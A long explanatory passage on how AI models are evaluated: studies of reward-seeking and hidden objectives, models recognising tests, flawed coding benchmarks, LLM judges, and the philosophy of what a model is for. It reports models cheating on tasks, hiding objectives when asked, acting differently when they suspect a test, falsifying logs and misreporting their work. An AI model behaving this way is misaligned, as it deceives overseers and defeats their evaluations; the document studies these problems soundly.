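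Højmark and colleagues list many limitations. Most of their tasks were short and simple, and the trend during training comes from a single run of one family of models. They only compared parties they had thought of, so something else, such as OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, might have influenced o3 more than the grader did. Retraining a model on millions of words could also change more than the intended belief, and they did not compare the original and retrained models broadly on unrelated tasks. The documents might have been more convincing for one party than another, but this can't explain why the gap grew across checkpoints trained on the same documents.

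A gap near zero on a new model is especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the planted beliefs never took hold. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked, and even then models did not always recall the beliefs during complicated tasks. More capable models might also notice that the beliefs were planted and hide their preferences. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to avoid modification or gain influence later. These two models could behave very differently once graders no longer had power over them.

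### An objective planted for auditors to find

The contrastive method requires researchers to suspect something in advance, in this case about graders, and an auditor may have no such suspicion. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested whether auditors could find an objective without knowing what to look for. Højmark and colleagues cite it as closely related to their own work because it also used fake documents to plant beliefs about what earns a high score.

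Anthropic trained a model on documents describing mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these mistakes. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of tricks. It usually did not admit this when asked.

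Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams had access to the model's internal parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, using prompts designed to make the model bypass its usual safeguards, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed to find the objective.

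This is encouraging for a developer that wants to audit its own models, but much less so for an outsider with ordinary access. Searching the training data also had an unusual advantage here, because Anthropic had planted the objective using documents that described it. If a model picks up a goal through reinforcement learning, as the late o3 checkpoint may have done, there may be no such document to find. People in an exercise like this can also expect that there is something to discover, while someone auditing an ordinary model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is anything to find.

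### When a model recognises the test

Most tests of a model's conduct depend on the model behaving as it would outside the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when someone was testing it. OpenAI's o3 developed this tendency during training that contained no alignment tests. According to OpenAI, the share of alignment test runs in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, while the share on tests of ability stayed at zero.

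Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In many of OpenAI's tests, o3 reasoned a lot about who might be checking its work but misbehaved as often as before, or more often. It also sometimes guessed wrong about what the test rewarded. To learn whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes.

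*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in a coding environment designed to tempt agents into a shortcut. In one condition, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without this line and in 7 percent with it. The line made hardly any difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57 and 53 percent.

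The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings "very tentative". Such runs are expensive, so peralice tested only one environment and one added line, choosing the line that had seemed most informative in earlier work. The post's title originally described Fable 5.2 as very paranoid, but peralice changed it after a reader's comment.

The added line reveals a test, but it also says that the benchmark measures behaviour, which hints that how the agent solves the task matters as well as whether it does. An agent that wanted to do what its user intended might reasonably drop the shortcut on learning this, just as Hoang's chess agent stopped using the engine when the instructions became clearer. Fable 5.1 mostly ignored the same line, so Fable 5.2 is evidently more responsive to it, but the experiment doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 was responding to the hint or to being tested.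 A useful comparison would be a line that announces a test of speed or correctness. If the shortcuts also declined then, awareness of the test would be the better explanation.

Other results from peralice make it harder to believe that Fable 5.2 had simply become honest. In peralice's tempting environments, it cheated in about 10 percent of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, cheated in about 30 percent. Some of the runs marked as cheating first looked like grader mistakes because the model described its work so innocently, but a closer reading showed that it had reported numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited flaws in a benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap. Low rates of cheating in published tests, such as Gray Swan's for Fable 5.2, may therefore understate how often the model cheats when nothing suggests a test.

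Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 knew it was being tested by examining the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards against misuse. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to some choice it made, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. In most of those transcripts, it could have affected only a trivial choice, or it could have kept the model from misconduct it would have committed if it had thought the situation was real.

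### Does a model have a single objective?

There may be no single thing that a model pursues for these methods to find. Turner's account of training suggests that a model has several narrower drives instead, because each reward strengthens habits tied to a particular situation. A model might do what pleases users in conversation, and reason about graders only in coding tasks that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues accept this, and treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has on a given set of tasks and may lack on others.

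Their results fit neither extreme well. The grader's influence on o3 grew clearly on short Python problems but less clearly on longer programming exercises, which would be odd if one drive governed everything, though the model may also have recalled the documents less often during the longer exercises. Unrelated habits would not usually shift together, but o3's choices about loops, quotation marks and error handling tended to, and its willingness to break promises went along with its willingness to falsify logs.

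o3's written reasoning gives another reason for doubt. OpenAI found it difficult to say even whether the model thought it was in a test, because its reasoning could swing between "evaluation" and "training" or use the words interchangeably. The model may have had a definite aim that its reasoning obscured. It is also possible that it had no settled view of its situation, and put together a new justification each time.

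A model without a single objective is not necessarily safer. It could still do what its grader rewards rather than what its developers want in exactly the tasks where they rely on it most, and an auditor who found nothing wrong in conversation would have learned little about how it behaves when coding. But researchers can use these experiments without settling whether the model has a single objective. If they find that a particular checkpoint does what its grader rewards rather than what its developers want on certain coding tasks, they can predict what it will do on the next such task.

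## What a test score shows about a claim

Suppose a company says that its model can do a software engineer's work. As evidence it gives a score of 80 percent on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Getting from the score to the claim takes at least five inferences, and each of them can fail:

1. The marking is right. It isn't if the tests accept broken code or reject good code.
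2. The model worked out its answers. It may instead have seen them in training or found them online.
3. The tasks are a fair sample of the job. A benchmark may contain only small repairs, while engineers also decide what to build and review each other's code.
4. The conditions are like those at work. An engineer can ask questions and revise a draft after criticism, but a model being tested often gets one attempt.
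5. The score is high enough. If one change in five is wrong and nobody knows which, an employer has to check them all.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) found that weaknesses like these are common. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found problems with the abilities the benchmarks were meant to measure, the choice of tasks and the scoring. Only about 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Even on a benchmark of 500 randomly chosen tasks, a model that would solve 80 percent of such tasks in the long run will usually score between 76.5 and 83.5 percent, so a two-point lead may be luck.

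### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers began routinely reporting scores on it when they released models. Its 500 tasks come from problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests that will check it. To pass, the change must fix the reported problem and leave everything else working. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 from those.

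In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of those problems.

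Some tests were so narrow that they rejected correct repairs. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair failed if it gave the function another name. Other tests checked for faults that the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had repaired at the same time.

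The audit covered problems that o3 found hard, so the rate of faulty tests across the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But 59.4 percent of the 138 audited problems is 82. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent, not far above the best score at the time. A model could score higher, because a correct repair sometimes happens to match what a faulty test expects.

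A model can also pass a faulty test because it has memorised the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, which involved the software Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, trying different prompts over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original repairs or exact details of problem descriptions. For one task, Gemini did so from the identifier alone. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases. A review by the research group Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, also rates the older benchmark "Flawed".

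### Would the project accept the code?

Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) studied changes that agents from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. The projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, a model that scores 60 percent would produce an acceptable change for only about 30 percent of the tasks.

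Part of this gap may exist because the agents had no chance to revise their changes after a maintainer's comments, as a human programmer normally would. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. Still, OpenAI found good code that failed and METR found unacceptable code that passed. The score could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of useful work, and adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct it.

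Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed FrontierCode to test whether a maintainer would merge a change into the project (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests check the code, and criteria written by maintainers cover its behaviour, its effect on existing functions, its style and the project's conventions. Epoch's verdict on that version is "Not enough info".

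Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October. It draws on more projects and includes security repairs and work to make programs faster. The model solutions change 67 percent more files than those in version 1.1. Cognition tested the same models on both:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
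| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 is third on the older version, less than five points behind the leader, and last on the newer one, more than 21 points behind. A ranking of coding models can evidently depend heavily on the tasks. Cognition wanted the new tasks to be harder as well as more varied, so the lower scores don't show which version is closer to an engineer's everyday work.

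The percentages are also easy to misread. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion that the graders treat as blocking. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. A model could average 45.5 percent by getting about that score on every task, or by scoring 91 percent on half of them and zero on the rest. The second model would be much more useful to a maintainer who could tell the good changes from the bad.

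### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI tested models on its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Six models received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

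The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. A model can meet most of the criteria and still finish few of the tasks. If a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 60 percent of the time. With a 65 percent chance, it does so about 1 percent of the time.

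Real criteria are not independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models did well on the easier ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This was itself a validity error, because the experiment had partly measured the token limit.

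Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that scored highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

This is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that an employer can use a model's work without checking it. It is weaker evidence about software engineers, because much of the work was not programming and the models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. The evidence also comes from only one employer and a handful of tasks. A model that fails alone may do well when a colleague comments on its work.

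The choice of tasks also limits what the result can show. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test useful for comparing new models, but the average score then can't show how much of Epoch's work a model could take over.

### Errors at several stages

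Some tests of agents use other models to write the tasks, play the user or judge the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, combines the errors from these stages in one formula:

total validity ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ stands for the validity of the tasks, V₂ for how well simulated users match real ones, and V₃ for the validity of the judging. If the stages lose 30, 20 and 25 percent of the valid information, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42 percent, remains.

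Caban presents this as a heuristic, and the 42 percent depends on the losses being independent. If each loss is the share of tasks that a stage spoils, the share that survives could be anywhere from 25 percent, when no two stages spoil the same task, to 70 percent, when the spoiled tasks overlap as much as possible. The formula is therefore a useful warning that small faults add up, but a poor way to calculate what is left.

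The evidence for the faults themselves is firmer. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. On one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent. Another study compared simulated customers with real people on retail tasks and found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

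Caban could not give a value for V₃ for any of the paper's five test configurations. Most of the benchmarks score results with a single fixed rule, so there is no second rater to compare with. The remaining benchmark partly uses a language model as a judge, but nobody has published a comparison of the model's scores with human scores.

### Language models as judges

Testers often use a language model to mark answers or choose the better of two, as do developers who train on such judgements. This is much cheaper than paying people to read thousands of essays or programs, but someone first has to check whether the model's judgements are accurate.

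Testers usually check a judge model by comparing its judgements with people's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also found that judge models could favour the first answer or the longer one, and might favour their own answers. A tester can catch the order bias by asking twice with the order reversed. Caban adds that judge models have made mistakes in arithmetic and have misjudged speakers of some dialects.

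A high rate of agreement can mean very little when most answers get the same mark. Suppose two graders each approve 90 percent of answers. If they did so at random, they would still agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the graders actually agree 85 percent of the time, kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing agents, and 26 of them reported no measure that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

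In the survey, agreement also depended on the question. Three language models from different companies repeated Caban's classification of the papers. The four raters agreed well on whether a paper reported a chance-corrected measure at all, with a score of 0.834 on a similar scale. They agreed less on whether each paper had used a measure that suited its design, and their estimates of the share with a problem ranged from 60.7 to 84.4 percent. A judge that reliably checks whether something is present may be much less reliable at deciding whether it is appropriate.

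Caban proposes a minimum agreement score between judges of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 where scores decide whether a company can deploy a system. These are sensible targets for consistency, but judges can agree and still be wrong, for example when they both overrate a bad answer because it is long.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics avoids most of these problems when someone writes both a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that every step follows from fixed rules. The proof covers every case the theorem mentions, whereas ordinary software tests try a limited number of inputs. Whether the model remembered the proof matters only if the claim is about the model's ability to find one.

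Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua caution that not every reward used in mathematical training is perfectly aligned. The checker verifies the proof of the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches what they meant, which is easy to get wrong. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem that looks like the intended one but is much easier to prove.

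A mismatch can also begin in the original statement of a problem. In late 2025 Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on Thomas Bloom's website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of certain powers. The version that Aristotle proved allows the zeroth power, which is always 1, and this makes the problem fairly easy. Erdős and three co-authors had posed a harder version without the zeroth power in a 1996 paper, and the proof did not settle that version. Erdős's later wording left some doubt about which version he meant, so no checker could have caught the difference.

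*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a widely used set of competition problems, each written in both ordinary language and Lean, and found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half of them.

Checking a theorem's statement is usually far less work than checking a long proof, since a reader only has to understand the statement and its definitions. That makes formal proof the strongest grader available. Programmers can use the same method to prove that code meets a written specification, but there is no such specification for "code that a maintainer would be glad to accept".

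### Measuring the distance from a request

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) propose measuring how far an agent's actions depart from what its user meant. Ordinary requests leave most of their conditions unstated. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't expect a bag of raw beans, or a cup snatched from a stranger. They suggest judging the agent's actions against what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

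They distinguish two ways to fall short. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, follows the wording of a request in a way the user never wanted, for example by changing someone's phone number to stop spam calls. A "golem" genie achieves what the user wanted but does damage in the process, for example by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. Simple mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, don't count.

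A test would give agents realistic tools in a sealed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. It might also repeat a request in different contexts, each calling for a reasonable person to act differently. Schneier and Raghavan want to run the same model with different tools and degrees of freedom, because the surrounding software affects what an agent does. The score would focus on the worst behaviour and weight each failure by its harm, so an agent that misread ten harmless requests would score better than one that emptied a bank account once. Testers would also have to measure whether the agent finished its work, since an agent that refused every task would otherwise get a perfect score.

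Parts of such a test already exist. ImpossibleBench includes tasks with no honest solution, and *No More, No Less* counts unrequested actions, but neither covers the range of work that Schneier and Raghavan have in mind. Clive Robinson, a reader of their essay, doubted that anyone could keep the test sealed and cited the attack on Hugging Face. Models that recognise tests would also be a problem.

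The proposal has no formula yet, and the hardest part of writing one will be defining what a reasonable person would accept. Most people would agree that an agent shouldn't hack an airline, but they might disagree about whether it should book a much more expensive flight or stop and ask when the cheap one is full. A genie benchmark would need several people to judge cases like that, and its results would have to include how often they agreed.

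## Who decides what a system is for

Most people would say that a chatbot fails when it invents a stranger's birthday. They assume that it is for giving true answers, or at least for something that a made-up date doesn't help with. We usually accept the builder's account of what a system is for, but philosophers who study artefacts (things people make to use) have proposed several other ways to decide, and these give different answers for a language model.

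### Where an artefact gets its purpose

The simplest view is that an artefact is for whatever its maker intended. This works for most tools when they are new, but Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, point out that uses change. Aspirin was once only a painkiller, but people now also take a lower daily dose to prevent blood clots. Makers also tend to have several intentions. A company may produce a phone to increase its market share, but nobody would say that is what the phone is for. Anyone who relies on makers' intentions therefore has to say which ones count, and that includes critics who say a company's chatbot is really for making money.

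Ruth Millikan proposed in a 1984 book that a thing's "proper function" comes from its history. The function is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why they survived. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, illustrates the idea with frogs. Some brain activity in ancestral frogs carried information about flies, which helped the frogs multiply. The same activity in a living frog therefore has the function of carrying information about flies, although nobody intended it to.

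Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training a language model is the kind of selection process that can give it a function. Training keeps the changes to a model's parameters that lower its loss or raise its reward, so on this view the model's function is close to its training target. But companies also select among finished models. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of its flattery, which training had favoured. Someone who takes this view therefore has to decide which round of selection determines the model's function.

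According to *Dispositionalism and dysfunction*, Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, took a thing's function to be its causal contribution to the workings of some larger system. This definition doesn't depend on the thing's maker or history. A heart's function is to pump if we are explaining how blood circulates, and to make a noise if we are explaining how a doctor uses a stethoscope. A language model likewise has one function at a customer-service desk and another in a scam, where it contributes by writing believable lies. Philosophers disagree about whether anything can malfunction on this view, or whether a part that stops contributing just plays a different role.

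Houkes and Vermaas start from use plans, which are series of actions that someone takes to reach a goal with the help of objects, such as filling a pot with water and a filter with grounds to make coffee. On their definition, people can justifiably say that an object has a function within a plan if they believe, and can justify believing, that the object can perform that function and that the plan works partly for that reason. They must also have either passed the plan and these beliefs on to others or received them from the plan's designer, who need not have made the object. Proper use means following a plan that has special status because recognised designers endorse it. A screwdriver therefore isn't a paint-can opener, even though people open cans with it.

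Suppose a user asks an assistant like ChatGPT, with no access to a search engine, for a stranger's birthday, and it gives a confident wrong date:

| Source of the purpose | What the assistant is for | Is the wrong date a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's intention | Giving helpful, accurate answers | Yes |
| Selection by text prediction | Continuing text as people would | Not clearly, since people's text usually has a date there |
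| Selection by raters | Giving answers that raters prefer | Not if raters would have believed it |
| Role in a larger system | Supplying details for a novel, or facts for a background check | No for the novel, probably yes for the background check |
| The user's plan | Whatever the user has good reason to think it can do | Only if the user had good reason to expect the right date |

We can use different accounts of a system's function for different purposes. A customer who wants to hold a builder to its word needs the builder's intention, while an engineer who wants to predict the model's behaviour is better off looking at what training selected, because the intention affected that behaviour only through training. In these terms, the gap between an intended purpose and a training target is a gap between the function the builder intended and the one training selected.

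The conference abstract argues for what it calls deployment functions. Anything people design, deploy or use a system to do is one of its functions, so a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, whatever its training rewarded. Parts of the system get functions from what they contribute, even if no engineer knows about them. Roman concrete, for example, lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. On the abstract's account, forming these plates was the minerals' function, although the Romans could not have known it.

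This definition would let researchers who look inside a model call one of its parts faulty, but it is very permissive. If use alone is enough, a fraudster who uses a model to defraud people gives it that function, and the model malfunctions when it refuses. The abstract also describes these researchers' concerns as largely unrelated to history, but a model's history matters to anyone who wants to know why it misbehaves. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins because a reward model had favoured goblins in training, and nobody could have worked that out from how people used the models.

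### Truth or the sound of it

In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that shows no concern for the truth, unlike a lie, which the speaker believes to be false. They say ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they must reflect its design, which is to produce text that people can't distinguish from human writing.

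Hicks and colleagues call this soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They think ChatGPT may meet this condition too, because it presents itself as someone with beliefs and something to say. They also object to calling its false statements hallucinations, partly because the same process produces its true statements.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to something that isn't an agent. The argument that ChatGPT can bullshit without intentions does seem too broad. A thermostat has no intention of conveying the temperature, but nobody calls its display bullshit. Hicks and colleagues considered a similar objection about rocks and books, and answered that ChatGPT produces text of its own and is designed in a way that helps bullshit succeed. A thermostat's display produces text too, so the argument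 depends on what builders designed ChatGPT to do.

Wheeler (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the source of the thermostat example. When a thermostat works, its display states a truth, because its designers built it to do that. Wheeler argues that language models' designers likewise built them to answer people's queries with true sentences. An exact copy of a model that came together by accident, without designers or human text behind it, would state no truths, even if it produced the same words.

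Wheeler borrows the term "proper function" from Millikan but bases the function on the designers' intentions. Hicks and colleagues compare ChatGPT's development to artificial selection when they argue that its output is hard bullshit. They and Wheeler therefore disagree partly because they look for a system's purpose in different places.

Current training methods count against both descriptions. As Goldstein and Levinstein say, text prediction puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but later training adds other rewards. Some of those rewards depend on truth. The Tulu team had answers rated for truthfulness, OpenAI includes correctness among its reward signals, and DeepSeek-R1's main reward in mathematics was for correct answers. Hicks and colleagues quote two researchers who wrote in 2022 that nothing in the design of language models is meant to handle arithmetic. That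 was a fair description of text prediction, but R1 would have earned no accuracy reward for a wrong sum that sounded right. On the selection view, getting sums right is therefore one of R1's functions.

Wheeler's claim is also too broad. A thermostat's sensor and display have one job, but people often ask language models for creative writing or brainstorming, where truth may not matter. Even for factual questions, builders sometimes score models in ways that reward guessing. Much of Wheeler's evidence about how ChatGPT works comes from asking ChatGPT, which told Wheeler that its answers accurately repeat public documentation. That may well be true, but the answers are weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff intended.

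Whether "bullshit" is a good description depends on the model and the task. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, two Google models mostly declined the questions they couldn't answer, while Claude Fable 5.2 more often got them wrong. People who don't care about the truth rarely keep admitting they don't know, so the word fits the Google models badly, at least on that test.

Hicks and colleagues could reply that a model may be accurate and still be indifferent to truth. This is a fair point, since the late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 was honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But researchers needed an experiment to learn this, because they could not have inferred it from o3's start as a text predictor.

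### The purpose of a system is what it does

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in systems. He liked to say that the purpose of a system is what it does. In *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) recommended this as a better starting point than assumptions about people's good intentions. He saw no point in claiming that a system is for something it constantly fails to do.

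In one of Beer's examples, a car company moved spare parts between garages so slowly that his car developed new faults while it waited for repair. The company may have seen this as a system for keeping little money tied up in parts, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them. He accepted that purposes depend on the observer, and Quality Digest quotes his view that a good observer infers them from a system's actions. *Systems* (2024), a popular account of the saying, is less cautious. It recommends assuming from the start that "the machine is never broken" and that a system's results are exactly what its design was meant to produce.

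The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the saying in his April 2025 post *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. A cancer hospital may cure only two-thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. New York's buses emit carbon dioxide, but the city runs them to carry passengers. Alexander also complained that people who use the saying tend to pick the effect they like least and call it the purpose.

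*Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a follow-up whose title abbreviates the saying, adds that knowing a system's intended purpose helps people predict what it will do. For example, Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to stop Israeli infiltration. Someone who knows that it is trying to stop infiltration will expect it to question security staff and intercept messages, which would be hard to predict from its results alone.

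The best reply came from a reader called Rob, who pointed out that Beer was a consultant. Consultants meet clients whose systems don't achieve their stated purposes, and who resist change by restating them. Rob argued that if clients know the results and keep the system anyway, they have tacitly accepted those results as its real purpose.

This seems right about responsibility but not about purpose. The hospital also keeps treating patients although it knows that many will die, because it has no better treatment. New York knows that its buses emit carbon dioxide and could stop them, but it doesn't run them for that reason. Still, if people know about a bad result, could reasonably prevent it and choose not to, their intentions don't excuse them.

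OpenAI could fairly deny that the purpose of the GPT-4o update was to flatter people, because it withdrew the update within days. A company that knowingly kept such a model for years would have a much weaker case. If it kept the model because flattered users came back more often, flattery would be one of the model's functions on Millikan's view as well as Beer's.

It can also be hard to say what a system does. The CoinRun agent's behaviour in training fitted several goals equally well, and Beer's maxim gives no reason to prefer one over another.

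Alexander concedes that inferring a purpose from behaviour makes sense for systems that nobody designed. A trained model is only partly designed, because its builders design its training but not most of the habits it acquires. Their intentions are a poor guide to those habits, but they help predict which ones the builders will try to remove.

### When the builder lists no uses

A calculator has a fixed set of operations, so it is easy to tell when someone uses it as something else, such as a paperweight. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any request, and its builder has no complete list of uses. Houkes and Vermaas noticed a similar problem in 2009 with mobile phones, which did so many things that they seemed to belong to many definite use plans, or clearly to none.

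"Use beyond design" therefore can't mean a use missing from the builder's list. It also can't just mean a forbidden use. A model may be very good at writing scam emails that its builder forbids, and the builder may never have thought of some harmless use that it would gladly allow. If the builder says the model is for anything people can ask in words, no request is beyond its design, and the phrase gives users no information.

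It is more useful to ask what the builder has tested. Suppose a builder has tested a model thoroughly on repairs to Python projects, briefly on old banking software, and never on the private programming language of one factory's machines. The builder has good evidence about the Python repairs and too little about the factory's programs, but there is no sharp line between the two. The conditions of use matter too. Tests in which a doctor reviews every answer provide little evidence that patients can rely on the same model without a doctor.

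An unplanned use that works is not a failure. Aspirin didn't fail as a painkiller when it turned out to prevent clots. An unplanned success also doesn't make a system less valid, because validity depends on what people say the system does, and nobody had said it couldn't do this. But the new use of aspirin had its own plan, including a different dose, and there were reasons to believe the plan would work. Such reasons can come from people other than the original builder. For example, researchers provided support for using GPT-4 as a judge by comparing its judgements of other models' answers with people's.

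A few good results provide much less assurance. Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to translate instructions for patients into a language that none of its staff can read, and the chatbot makes a dangerous mistake in one translation out of a hundred. The chance that the first fifty contain no such mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, about 60 percent. If they contain none, the clinic would probably conclude that the chatbot works, and about ten of its next thousand patients would get dangerous instructions.

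If users find a valuable ability that the builder's tests missed, the builder should also worry a little, because the same tests may have missed harmful abilities.

When an unplanned use goes badly, responsibility depends partly on what the builder told people. Someone who breaks a screwdriver by using it as a chisel made a bad choice that the manufacturer did nothing to encourage. A builder that invites people to ask its model anything has encouraged many uses, most of which it hasn't tested, so it can't fairly dismiss every bad result by saying the model wasn't designed for that use.

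## Honest description of a tool used beyond its design

A builder can't test every use of a general-purpose model, but it can state what it designed the model for, what it tested and what it found. People who use the model for something new can do the same. Builders already publish documents with this information, and some of what they write has legal consequences.

### Model cards and behaviour specifications

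The most common document is the model card, a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) because people who wanted to use a model in a particular setting had no way of knowing how it would perform there. Raji, a co-author, later catalogued AI products that didn't do what their makers claimed.

A model card's section on intended use covers the uses and users the builder had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the out-of-scope part on warning labels for food and toys. One of their examples, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", is a good warning because users can easily check whether it applies to them. The card also gives test results, broken down by factors such as age or skin type where these matter, so readers can compare the intended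 uses with the evidence.

Many real warnings are harder to act on. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found cards warning that the builder had not trained the model to describe people or events accurately, so using it for this was out of scope. This is unusually frank about the training target, but someone who types a question into an app built on the model will probably never see the card. The card for Falcon-180B, an open language model, rules out production use without an adequate assessment of risks. That leaves the assessment to users and doesn't help them decide which uses are safe.

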